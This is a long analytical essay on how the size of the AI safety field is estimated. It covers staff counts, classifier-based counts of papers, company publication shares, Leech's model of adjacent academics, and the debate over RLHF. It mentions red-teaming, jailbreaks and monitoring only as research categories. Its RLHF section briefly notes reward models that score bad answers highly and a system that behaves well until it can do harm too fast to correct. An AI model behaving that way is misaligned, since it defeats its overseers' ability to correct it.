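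McAleese's rule probably explains much more of the difference. McAleese lists another 10 people at OpenAI under governance, and including them brings the count to 25. Six months of growth would raise it to about 28. Even if McAleese had missed half the people on these teams, the total would be only about 55. The other 145 or so would have to be in jobs that the rule excludes, unless the 200 is wrong.

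Mentat notes that the column's count leaves "safety role" undefined, although alignment research, red-teaming, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs. The column's opening also mentions AI's errors and its effects on users' mental health. Staff who work on those problems would fit in a count of safety-oriented roles, but many wouldn't be on a technical safety research team.

A broader rule may not fully explain the difference. Taking OpenAI and xAI out of the 373 leaves about 170 people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. McAleese puts the number at those two companies at 80, including governance staff at DeepMind. The second-hand figures are therefore about twice McAleese's for those companies, but the 200 for OpenAI is eight times McAleese's 25. OpenAI might have more people in product safety jobs. McAleese's guess for OpenAI could also be unusually low, or the 200 could come from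 a different kind of source than the other figures. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without a list of the jobs counted in the 200.

Replacing McAleese's 105 FTEs at these companies with 373 would raise the total for the whole field only from about 1,100 to about 1,370. A total of several thousand would have to include many more people from outside these companies.

### From 400 people to a few thousand

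80,000 Hours has published totals at both ends of this range. Its figure of about 400 comes from *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), which combines three estimates. One used the staff listed in the AI Watch database, another adapted Leech's method, which includes academics, and the third used McAleese's 2022 figures with small changes.

| Method | Technical FTEs | Governance and strategy FTEs | Sum |
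|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch database | 196 | 151 | 347 |
| Leech's method, adapted | 580 | 100 | 680 |
| McAleese's 2022 figures, adapted | 267 | 81 | 348 |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 | 419 |

Hilton took the geometric mean of the three numbers (the cube root of their product), rounded it to 400, and gave a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. One high number affects a geometric mean less than an ordinary average, which here would have been 458.

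The first and third sums are almost identical, but they don't strongly confirm each other, because both methods count staff at known organizations and probably miss many of the same people. Their governance estimates also differ by almost a factor of two. The method that includes academics gives a total nearly twice as high, but it is the least certain, with a 90% interval of 125 to 1,848 for technical work.

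McAleese and 80,000 Hours both arrived at 400, but their estimates are not independent, because Hilton's estimate for 80,000 Hours used McAleese's figures as one of its three inputs.

Hilton spent about two days on the estimate and doubted that more time would have helped much. Much of the uncertainty came from deciding what counts as working directly on the problem, which more data wouldn't settle. Hilton also estimated that about 800 people (with an interval of 2 to 2,357) were in complementary roles, such as support staff, but left them out of the 400.

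The current figure is much higher. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from AI that can match humans at most cognitive work. It cites a 2025 analysis that found 1,100 people, but says this may be an undercount because the analysis covered only organizations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety.

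That description fits McAleese's analysis only loosely, because the list includes general AI companies, university research groups and the European AI Office, none of which exists only for AI safety. The criticism is still right in substance, since McAleese agreed that the count misses people who work on safety elsewhere. 80,000 Hours also describes the 1,100 as people working on existential risks, but McAleese counted work on robustness and on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) regardless of whether existential risk motivated it.

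The estimates of 400 and a few thousand cover different groups, so the difference between them doesn't show how much either group grew. The 2023 estimate covered people working directly on existential risk from AI. The risks on the newer page include loss of control, small groups seizing power, easier access to biological weapons, war, and the treatment of AI systems that might have interests of their own. Someone studying the welfare of AI systems could fit the new description but probably not the old one. The page doesn't break down its few thousand, so readers can't tell how much of the increase comes from the wider subject, from organizations that earlier counts missed, or from hiring.

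80,000 Hours compares this figure with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, to show how small it is. But an employee total includes accountants and fundraisers, while the AI figure covers people whose work focuses on the risks. Including support staff can change such a figure a great deal. In 2023, Hilton's best guess was that there were twice as many people in complementary roles as in direct ones.

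## Counting research papers

Counting papers takes less guesswork than counting staff, because papers are public and an estimator can check each one against a written definition. But nobody can read every AI paper, so estimators use software to apply the definition. The total therefore depends on the software's mistakes as well as on the definition.

### From ETO's definition to a classifier

ETO defines AI safety research as work focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions with few harmful side effects. "Focused on" means that safety has to be an article's main subject, so an article on a more efficient training algorithm doesn't qualify just because more accurate systems also tend to be more robust. Developers often don't state their intentions, so ETO assumes they don't intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. A credit-scoring system that illegally discriminates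 by race has therefore failed at its intended function, even if it makes money for the bank. Side effects have to be direct, which excludes an article on how widespread AI might eventually destabilize some governments.

The definition ordinarily also includes the monitoring and control of AI systems. It leaves out research agendas, philosophical arguments about what fairness is, most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, and most policy research. ETO excludes most policy research because it usually concerns incentives for other people to build safer systems, not how to build them.

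Some of these exclusions affect work that people worried about catastrophe consider central. An article is less likely to qualify if its main contribution is to reframe a problem or define questions for future research. Taken literally, this criterion would probably exclude the influential *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which mainly sets out problems for others to solve. ETO's rules also exclude articles whose subject is unclear.

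To apply the definition to a large body of research, ETO first needed examples. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its Merged Academic Corpus, a database of over 280 million scholarly articles, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of them again, and the two readers agreed on 75%. Two people who each marked a random half of the articles as safety would agree on 50%, so even trained readers using the definition often disagreed about what it covers.

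ETO then added 15,000 unlabeled AI articles and wrote 83 labeling functions, crude rules for guessing whether an article is about safety. Most check for certain words, venues or publication years. ETO selected rules with at least 74% precision, meaning at least 74% of each rule's guesses were right. ETO combined the guesses to give every training article a rough label, then trained a classifier on those labels.

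On articles that staff had marked by hand, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. About 27 of every 100 articles it flagged were not about safety according to the staff, and it missed about 20 of every 100 that were.

### ETO's totals

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 through 2022, or 2% of all AI research. The next update reported 45,000 from 2018 through 2023, again about 2%.

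The latest update covers 2019 through 2024. A worldwide total follows from the figures for individual countries, because ETO gives both the number of articles with an author in each country and that number's share of all safety articles:

United States: 11,829 / 0.21 ≈ 56,300

China: 6,772 / 0.12 ≈ 56,400

ETO rounds the shares to whole percentages, so neither result is exact. But only a total between about 55,000 and 57,500 is consistent with the figures for all ten countries that ETO lists. An article with authors in two countries counts once for each, which doesn't affect the calculation because each country's share is separate. Articles without author affiliations could affect it. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, the online tool that displays these figures, such articles count toward overall totals but may be missing from the country sections. If ETO leaves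 them out when it calculates the shares, the full total is higher than 56,000.

The classifier's errors partly cancel out. If its precision and recall were the same across the whole database as in testing, about 15,000 of the 56,000 articles would be false positives, and it would have missed about 10,000 others. The corrected total would be 56,000 × 0.731 / 0.798, or about 51,000.

That correction may be too small. The hand-marked articles came partly from conferences and workshops relevant to safety, so safety work was probably more common among them than in AI research generally. False positives usually make up a larger share of what a classifier finds when its target is rarer. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine make up roughly 10% of English-language AI research, which implies a total of about two million AI articles. Wrongly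 flagging 1% of these would add about 20,000 articles to the safety total.

The three totals of 30,000, 45,000 and 56,000 are also a poor measure of growth, because they cover overlapping periods and ETO changed its data between updates. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that ETO removed one large commercial source, Web of Science, from the database. The American figures suggest that such changes affect the counts. In the second update, 30% of the 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, had American authors. The latest update has only 11,829, even though it replaces 2018 with 2024 and shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. If the data and methods had stayed the same, the American figure should have gone up.

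Two counts can also be similar in size but cover different research. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* identified 29,858 articles on "trustworthy AI" over five years. At the time, ETO's count of safety articles was about 30,000. The two groups overlap, but privacy is a prominent topic in the trustworthy AI articles and is mostly excluded from the safety count.

### Sorting conference papers

Silva and Oduro's count works differently. It covers only papers accepted at ten conferences from 2020 through 2025, and language models sort them by following written instructions, without training on human labels. Silva and Oduro used four classes:

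- AI safety, which covers aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems.
- AI ethics, which covers harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
- Reliability and explainable AI, which covers robustness, uncertainty and explanation in narrow or already deployed models.
- General machine learning, which covers everything else.

A first model read the titles and abstracts of all 69,290 papers and assigned each paper to one class. When unsure, it was instructed to choose safety or ethics, the opposite of ETO's rule for unclear articles. A second model then removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a minor topic. This left 2,182 safety papers (3.1% of the total) and 4,226 ethics papers.

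Most of the safety papers are recent. There were 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers), 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Safety overtook ethics in 2025 by only 69 papers. Moving 35 of that year's papers from safety to ethics would reverse the order, and several rules in the instructions could shift that many. For example, research on social bias in language models ordinarily counts as ethics, but counts as safety if the paper treats bias mainly as a problem for advanced models.

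The choice of conferences affects the count of ethics papers more than the count of safety papers. Leaving out the three ethics conferences would remove about a third of the ethics papers but only 63 safety papers, or 3% of the safety total.

Here are the largest kinds of safety research in the count:

| Subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 35% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19% |
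| Alignment training | 398 | 18% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 6% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 6% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work is hard for people to check) | 113 | 5% |
| Evaluations of harm and trustworthiness | 91 | 4% |

As the field grew, research on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking or constraining them rose from 18% to 60%. The number of papers on agent foundations, the theoretical study of how agents reason and decide, changed little at these conferences, from six of 34 in 2020 to about eight of 1,282 in 2025. Silva and Oduro also write that the subject "almost disappeared", but they base this on its share of papers, which fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

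### Interpretability and explainable AI

Interpretability is the largest subject in the table and one of the hardest to classify. It is close to explainable AI, which tries to show why a model produced a particular output, and some people use the two terms interchangeably. CSET, the Georgetown research center that runs ETO, notes in an earlier brief on AI safety research that interpretability is sometimes called explainability.

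ETO's definition of safety includes explainability, so ETO doesn't have to separate it from other safety research. Silva and Oduro do, and their rules can put similar techniques in three different classes. They count research as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent information or reason, as reliability if it explains a narrow model's outputs after the fact, and as ethics if the explanations are meant for the people a decision affects.

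A method that measures how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output could be used in safety, reliability or ethics research. Using it to learn how language models store facts would be safety research. Using it to show which part of an X-ray led a medical model to suspect a tumor would be reliability research, and using it to tell applicants why a bank refused them a loan would be ethics research. The classifier would have to use a paper's title and abstract to determine which of these the paper was about.

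The safety class also includes more interpretability research than its definition suggests. The definition refers to highly capable systems, but under the rules, interpretability research on toy models counts if it yields general insight. Adversarial robustness research has no similar exception, and counts as safety for large language models and AI agents but as reliability for narrow vision models. A reasonable argument for the difference is that a mechanism found in a toy model might also exist in a larger one, but lessons from attacks on vision models might carry over too.

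One group of papers shows how much this boundary matters. Roytburg and Miller had selected papers that matched at least one of 216 keywords and then had a language model check them. Silva and Oduro found 344 papers in their own collection that the earlier study had labeled as explainability, and compared the labels:

| Class under Silva and Oduro's rules | Share of the 344 explainability papers |
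|---|---|
| Reliability and explainable AI | 45% |
| Safety | 19% |
| Ethics | 18% |
| General machine learning | 18% |

An estimator who counts explainability as safety would include all 344 papers, while Silva and Oduro's rules would include about 66. The abstracts are often little help in classifying papers. Only 2% of the 761 interpretability papers mention harm that AI does to people or social groups, not counting general references to catastrophic risk. Excluding all 761 would lower safety's share of the conference papers from 3.1% to 2.1%.

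### Widening the definition on the same papers

The best way to measure the effect of a definition is to apply several definitions to the same papers. Across Silva and Oduro's whole collection, adding ethics to safety raises the count from 2,182 papers (3.1%) to 6,408 (9.2%).

They don't give a total for the reliability class, but an estimate is possible for the 4,317 papers that also appear in Roytburg and Miller's study. The comparison of labels gives the share of each earlier category that fell into each new class. Multiplying these shares by the number of papers in each category and adding up the results gives approximate totals for all four classes:

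| Classes counted as safety | Papers | Share of the 4,317 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 680 | 16% |
| Also reliability and explainable AI | 1,510 | 35% |
| Also ethics | 3,450 | 80% |

Adding reliability more than doubles the total, and also adding ethics brings it to about five times the original. The remaining 870 papers count as general machine learning under the new rules, though the earlier study had accepted them as safety, explainability or ethics.

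These proportions don't apply to machine learning as a whole, because Roytburg and Miller selected only papers that used the vocabulary of safety or ethics. Many papers on uncertainty or robustness use neither, so the reliability class is probably larger relative to safety among all conference papers. The figures also come from the first stage of sorting, before the second model removed papers that dealt with safety only in passing.

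None of these combinations quite matches ETO's definition, so adding whole classes to the narrow count can't reproduce ETO's count. ETO includes robustness, explainability and bias, which covers much of the reliability class and part of the ethics class. But it leaves out most research on privacy-preserving methods, and privacy accounts for 949 of Silva and Oduro's 4,226 ethics papers.

### Why ETO's total is so much larger

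ETO's total of about 56,000 articles is about 26 times Silva and Oduro's 2,182. ETO's broad definition can't explain the whole difference. The ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's collection accepted 69,290 papers in total, so 81% of them would have to count as safety work to reach 56,000.

Most of the difference comes from the number of papers each estimator started with. A total is the number of papers in the sampling frame multiplied by the share that counts as safety:

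ETO: 2,000,000 × 2.8% = 56,000

Silva and Oduro: 69,290 × 3.15% ≈ 2,182

ETO draws on about 29 times as many papers, because it includes journals, preprints and many more conferences. AI safety makes up a slightly smaller share of them, even though ETO defines it more broadly.

The definition may still have a sizeable effect, because the shares also depend on the kind of research each count covers. A leading machine learning conference probably has more papers on aligning language models than a typical engineering journal does, which would raise Silva and Oduro's share. ETO's broader definition raises ETO's share, and the two effects may roughly cancel out. To separate them, someone would have to apply ETO's definition to the conference papers, or Silva and Oduro's to ETO's database.

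The periods differ too. ETO's figures end in 2024, while 59% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers are from 2025. Without 2025, their count is 900. Comparing the same years would probably increase the ratio, unless more than half of ETO's articles were from 2019.

ETO's list of the most prolific companies gives some idea of what its wider frame includes. ETO credits Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and industrial equipment, with 93 safety articles, more than Nvidia's 83. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, so ETO credits each with at most 76 articles, the number for Baidu in tenth place. Both publish much of their research on their own websites, which a database of scholarly articles may not cover.

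### What companies publish

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts this company research. Finke used a language model to estimate, from each publication's title, the probability that it was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to yes or no, so a publication rated 60% likely to be about safety counted as safety and one rated 40% didn't. Titles alone can mislead, since a post named after a new model could contain a long safety evaluation.

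Finke fitted a curve to the yes-or-no results to estimate each company's safety share over time. The confidence intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly did, so the data only weakly supported ranking them. Finke still concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and suggested that someone judging only by current output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

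The most serious objection came from a commenter who said that companies rarely publish research that improves their best models. Finke had expected outsiders to see at least the successful results after about six months. The commenter doubted this, but added that many companies still publish commercially useful safety work.

If the commenter is right, safety's share of a company's publications could be far from its share of the company's research. Suppose a company has 20 safety projects and 180 capabilities projects, and publishes 15 of each a year. Safety makes up half of its publications but only a tenth of its research. If the company starts publishing 30 capabilities projects a year, safety's share of publications falls to a third, even though nobody has stopped working on safety. Finke acknowledged that something similar might explain the decline at Anthropic, where the people working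 on capabilities may just have become more vocal.

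## Judging work by its motive or by its content

Sorting papers by title and abstract means judging them by their content. Counting staff at safety organizations depends more on motive, because it involves assuming that people who join are worried about AI. The two approaches pick out much of the same work, but their differences can change a total by a factor of ten or more.

An intent-based criterion decides whether work counts as AI safety by what the researcher or funder is trying to achieve, while a content-based criterion decides by what the work is about. Either can be used with a broad or a narrow definition of safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition is intent-based because it requires a project to aim at reducing harm from AI. ETO also defines safety broadly, but its criterion is content-based because it considers an article's main subject.

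A university researcher might make medical imaging software harder to fool because hospitals need it to be reliable, without ever having thought about human extinction. An estimator who counts only people trying to prevent catastrophe would leave this work out, while one who counts robustness research regardless of motive would include it.

Suppose someone quits a job in finance to help prevent an AI catastrophe, then spends two years on a theory of artificial agents that turns out not to fit any system anyone builds. An estimator who judges work by its motive would count both years in full. One who judges it by content could consider either its subject or its usefulness. ETO considers the subject, so a failed project can qualify. Leech, in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, considered usefulness and defined AI safety as anything that helps solve the problem of controlling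 very advanced AI. Under that definition the two years would count for nothing, although nobody could have known that at the start.

### Finding out why people do the work

Estimators can't observe motives, so they look for signs of them, such as who employs the researchers, who funds them, where they post their ideas and which fellowships they have held. McAleese's list of organizations, for example, relies on employers. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) added up the budgets of projects that described themselves as focused on AI safety, or that people in the field had named as such. The 2016 total, about $6.6 million, left out anyone working on verification (proving that a system meets a specification) or transparency "for other reasons", partly because the relevance of such work is much harder to assess.

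Each of these signs can mislead. If a company does many kinds of research, working there is weak evidence of a person's motive. A grant reflects the funder's hopes, but the researcher may just need the money. A fellowship is evidence that someone was once interested. Counting people who post on forums includes hobbyists and leaves out people who keep their worries private.

The signs also give very different totals. In 2020 Leech looked at several lists of people connected with dedicated safety work:

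- 94 people had posted since late 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI alignment. Leech knew of 37 who worked on safety full-time.
- About 110 AI researchers appeared in a review of the field's 2019 publications.
- 400 people, almost all of them junior, belonged to an 80,000 Hours online group.
- The AI Watch database had 778 names, but many of these people were inactive or worked on existential risk more generally.

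The largest of these numbers is 21 times the smallest.

*TAI safety bibliographic database* (2020) used a written test of motive. It excluded any paper that someone would probably have written even without worrying about the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. A paper didn't have to mention this worry, because doing so would seem too strange in some institutions. Relevance to safety wasn't enough for inclusion, since that standard would have admitted every paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to fool a model.

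A machine learning researcher who had co-written one of the papers in the database objected to how this worked in practice. The compilers had included one paper with DeepMind co-authors but omitted another from the same year, by the same first author, that had four times as many citations. They had also included DeepMind papers but left out outside research on almost the same topics, even when the DeepMind papers built on it. The researcher suspected that the compilers were judging motive by an organization's brand.

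One of the compilers replied that most of those DeepMind papers should probably be removed too. The compiler added the missing papers for the time being but expected to remove them at the next review. The compiler also explained that "motivation" referred to whether the topic was unusually likely to lead to later safety results for transformative AI, not to the author's personal reasons. That definition is much closer to a test of content.

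The compilers chose this test because they lacked the expertise to judge the research itself. They relied on authors to explain how a paper related to transformative AI, and admitted that an author could make a non-expert see a stronger connection than there was. Judging work by its motive is easier than judging it by its content, but it favors people who write about their motives.

Counting only papers from safety organizations can also distort a trend. The compilers found 73 technical papers from these organizations in 2019 and 50 in 2020, a drop of 32%. When they included papers from elsewhere, the drop was from 92 to 82, or 11%. They suspected they were missing some papers from 2020, but had no convincing explanation for the decline.

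### Finding out what the work is about

People usually judge content by keywords, abstracts and expert opinion. Keywords fail when people use the same words for different things. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* (2023) predicted that universities' share of the field would grow. One reader warned in a comment that academics usually mean something different by "AI safety", and expected most new funding to go to problems like keeping cars from hitting pedestrians. Keywords also miss relevant work that uses other terms. Leech noted that Stanford's Center for AI Safety never mentioned alignment or human-level AI, although it worked on many of the topics Leech considered relevant to both.

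An abstract is better evidence of a paper's subject, but it may not show whether the paper is useful. A commenter on Leech's post believed that more than 90% of research on explaining AI decisions did very little to reveal how models work internally, because its main goal was to increase users' trust. If that is right, a classifier could correctly identify the subject of every such paper and still greatly overstate how much they help control advanced AI.

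Experts can make finer distinctions, but they are slow and often disagree. This is one reason to do as Leech did and estimate the relevant share of a whole field instead of judging its papers one by one.

### Leech's model of adjacent academics

Leech multiplied the 84,000 to 103,000 academics working on AI by the relevant share of their work:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work on capabilities, and S is the share on present-day safety. CS is the part of capabilities research that also serves present-day safety, and SL is the part of present-day safety work that carries over to advanced AI. C × CS × SL covers capabilities research that helps by way of present-day safety, while S × SL covers research that already deals with present-day safety.

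Leech argued that robustness research improves both safety and capability, because a system that noise can reliably break is both unsafe and less capable. Leech also pointed out that six of the 11 proposals in a survey of ways to align advanced AI relied on transparency, which many academics were already studying.

Here is an example with illustrative values that are not Leech's own. Suppose that C = 0.8, S = 0.02, CS = 0.1 and SL = 0.1:

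SR = (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1) + (0.02 × 0.1) = 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.01

One percent of a field of 90,000 is 900 people. Leech's 80% discount for adjacent work reduces the 900 to the equivalent of 180 dedicated researchers, and a 98% discount would reduce it to 18.

Doubling one share at a time shows how much each affects the result:

| Change to the example | Relevant share | People | After an 80% discount |
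|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 900 | 180 |
| S rises from 0.02 to 0.04 | 1.2% | 1,080 | 216 |
| CS rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.8% | 1,620 | 324 |
| SL rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 2.0% | 1,800 | 360 |

SL affects the result most because it appears in both products. The amount of research explicitly on present-day safety matters much less, because most of the relevant work in this example comes from capabilities research, which is far larger. The size of the field hardly matters, since using 84,000 or 103,000 people instead of 90,000 gives 840 or 1,030 before the discount.

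The discount matters as much as SL because both multiply the whole result, and people disagree widely about how large the discount should be. A commenter named Vojta asked how much of its usefulness research on a relevant topic loses if the researcher doesn't know about existential risk from AI. Vojta thought the loss might be only 10% but wouldn't have been too surprised by 98%. In the example, a 10% loss gives 810 people and a 98% loss gives 18.

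The discount and SL are also hard to tell apart because both depend on how much of today's research will carry over to advanced AI. If SL were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the model would give 90 people, and the 80% discount would reduce them to 18. Someone who expects little of the research to carry over can therefore reach the same total as someone who thinks unfocused research is nearly worthless.

Leech defines safety by content, but motive still affects the weighting, because adjacent researchers count for less if they are working on something else. Motive also determines who counts as adjacent. Leech thought perhaps a third of dedicated safety work took place at universities, and counted it with the dedicated work to avoid double-counting.

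### What the commenters disputed

The commenter Buck thought that alignment probably needs focused attention and that dedicated researchers do about 70% of the work by value. Buck still gave about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the two groups' relative contributions.

Buck's 70% implies a discount of about 95% for adjacent academics, given the 900 in the example and Leech's figure of 110 dedicated researchers. If those 110 people do 70% of the work, the 900 academics together contribute as much as 110 × 3/7, or about 47, dedicated researchers, which is about 0.05 each. Under Leech's 80% discount, the dedicated researchers would do only 38% of the work.

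Buck also questioned Leech's evidence. Leech had listed nine relevant academic contributions from about two decades, such as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behavior. But Leech had also named two pieces of dedicated safety work from 2019 alone that seemed more significant than any of the nine. Leech answered that the nine were examples that came to mind, and that if a non-specialist could name so many, there were probably others. This fairly answers the charge that academia produced only nine useful things, but it doesn't support the 80% figure, because nobody had assessed the value of either group's work.

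Leech readily agreed that value was a better measure than headcount and asked whether anyone had reviewed contributions to alignment. In response to the argument about focused attention, Leech agreed that it would help to divide the problem into parts and see where indirect work was least useful, but was nervous about adding more adjustable numbers to a model that already had so many.

Some commenters raised problems that no single discount could fix. One suggested that general progress in AI helps with any related problem but with diminishing returns, so past research might need a mild discount and future research a steep one. Another thought that nearly all dedicated work advances safety more than capabilities, while most academic AI research is neutral or advances capabilities more. If research that speeds up capabilities makes the problem worse, some of it should have a negative weight,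 which a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't allow.

A total can also hide a shortage of one kind of work. One commenter argued that robustness and alignment are probably both necessary, so a surplus of robustness research wouldn't make up for a lack of alignment research. Leech agreed that direct work was still necessary.

The average weight may also matter less than a few exceptional papers. A commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* expected most academic safety research to miss the problem of preventing extinction but thought 0.05% of it could prove critical. That would be 28 of the roughly 56,000 articles in ETO's count. Giving every article the same small weight might produce a reasonable total, but it wouldn't show how much depended on those 28.

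### Does adjacent work make the field less neglected?

Leech concluded that AI safety was less neglected than earlier figures had implied. Benjamin Todd replied that most causes have adjacent research, so Leech's point would lower AI safety's priority only if AI safety benefited more from such research than other causes did. As an example, another commenter said that many academics study animals and some of their findings matter for the welfare of farmed animals, but that it would be odd to conclude from this that animal welfare is not neglected.

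Todd referred to an 80,000 Hours article that compares research on aging with biomedical research as a whole. Few people work directly on preventing aging, and most of the progress probably comes from biomedical researchers with other aims. 80,000 Hours still usually counts only direct effort, and considers indirect effort when judging how much difference more direct effort would make. A count based on intent therefore works for this purpose, if readers don't take it to include all the relevant research.

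Leech accepted that the ranking of causes wouldn't change if every cause benefited equally. But Leech thought the absolute amount of work still mattered, because people planning safety research needed to know whether thousands of academics were likely to join them. Leech concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound", and hadn't expected the estimate to change the priority of AI safety, since even the larger field was tiny compared with investment in capabilities.

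That seems about right. It would be surprising if none of the research by tens of thousands of academics helped, and Leech left out industry, other academic fields and academics' influence on students and policy. But Leech's result can be 18 or 810 depending on one guess, so it doesn't justify adding a particular number of academics to a staff count.

Funding estimates have the same problem. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023) puts academia's yearly contribution at between $220,000 and $64 million. The low figure covers only academics connected with effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on existential risk, while the high figure includes other academics' contributions. The overview's best guess is $1 million, close to the low figure, which is based on motive. It then adds $10 million for a US National Science Foundation program because the program's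 description covers subjects such as monitoring AI systems and examining their internal logic. Most of the $11 million total is therefore included because of the work's content.

### Who is behind the conference papers

Leech also expected that academia might eventually do far more safety work than the dedicated community. A 2026 count of papers at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) offers some support. The study used a language model to find safety papers, then searched their full texts for links to a list of safety organizations, fellowship programs and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text (16%) had one.

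An estimator who used these links as evidence of motive would count 150 papers in 2026 and conclude that the dedicated community's output had grown thirtyfold since 2019. An estimator who went by content would count all 954, about 106 times the 2019 figure. Papers without a known link account for 85% of the increase. The growth rates are unreliable because they start from so few papers, but the difference between 150 and 954 doesn't depend on the 2019 counts.

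The number of links is reported as a lower bound. The count covered only groups on its list and only the affiliations on a paper's first page and at the beginning of its acknowledgments, and it missed an estimated 10% or so of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 150 to about 167. For the 2026 share to match the 2019 share, the count would have had to miss 380 papers.

The 150 papers with known links to listed groups set a lower bound on links but not on motive, because the list includes large AI companies, whose researchers may have commercial reasons for their work. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 of the safety papers from all years but led only 42 of them, so people who worked elsewhere were often in charge. The 150 also leave out papers by worried professors with no link to a listed group. If a quarter of the other 804 papers came from people trying to prevent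 catastrophe, the intent-based total would be about 350, more than twice the number with known links.

The conference figures also can't show whether academia is taking over the field, because companies can do a growing share of safety work without submitting it to conferences. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that AI companies increasingly do the work of making models safe and secure.

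The count also includes a language model's rating of how centrally each safety paper addressed safety, on a seven-point scale. An estimator could turn those scores into relevance weights, but a paper can be entirely about safety and still do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Its authors wanted to score relevance to existential risk as well, but didn't because they found that language models were poor at judging it and that people's judgments sometimes contradicted one another.

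## Training models on human feedback

Methods are especially hard to separate from the motives behind them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Safety researchers developed it, and AI companies now use it to make better products. Counting everyone who works with it would include much of a company's model-training staff, but excluding them all would leave out people whose whole job is making models honest.

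### How the method works

A language model that has only learned to predict text isn't much of an assistant. If someone asks it a question, it may continue with more questions, as a list of exam problems would. RLHF changes this in three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one.
2. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is 73%.
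3. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so the quantity to maximize is r − β × drift, where β sets the size of the penalty.

Each step can fail. People may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model may score some bad answers highly, and the last step will tend to train the language model to give those answers.

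Safety researchers wanted to train models on human feedback because people often can't write down exactly what they want from a system but can recognize it. Companies wanted the method because it makes models follow instructions. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it as both a basic technique for studying alignment and a practical method for deployed systems, and calls for a critical look at how the two roles relate.

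### Christiano's defense

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in 2023. He recalled that before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took little interest in its deeper problems. For example, people may be unable to judge the consequences of what a system does, or a system might behave well until it can do harm too quickly for anyone to correct. Proposed remedies, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also required training on expensive judgments. Christiano wanted to get basic RLHF working so that people would start on the remedies.

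He also thought that warnings about how RLHF might fail would persuade few people if nobody had built it or seen the failure.

He thought the effect on capabilities was small. Companies could do nearly as well with imitation learning, in which a model copies good example answers, and someone else would have developed RLHF eventually. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

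Christiano wanted each RLHF project to come with an argument that it helps with an important failure. He did not claim that all RLHF work is alignment research, and his rule is stricter than the one many estimators would apply.

### The case against it

ChatGPT had come out about two months earlier. One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic thought imitation learning would not have been an adequate substitute for RLHF, because it gave developers less control over what a chatbot said.

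Christiano answered that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT for conversation and made it much easier to try, and that the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved. In the comparisons he had seen, a model trained with RLHF was only modestly better than one trained on examples. The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly after its launch, as evidence of what happens without RLHF, though the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was a guess.

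Christiano and the critic were closer than they first seemed. The critic put total AI investment for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano said he could probably accept that ChatGPT had raised it by $10 billion, or 2–5%. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI one to four weeks closer, while the critic estimated eight to 16 weeks.

Another commenter argued that if, as claimed, someone else would have developed RLHF, Christiano's work did little good as well as little harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters. That is a fair answer, but it also applies to the harm, since investment can arrive sooner too.

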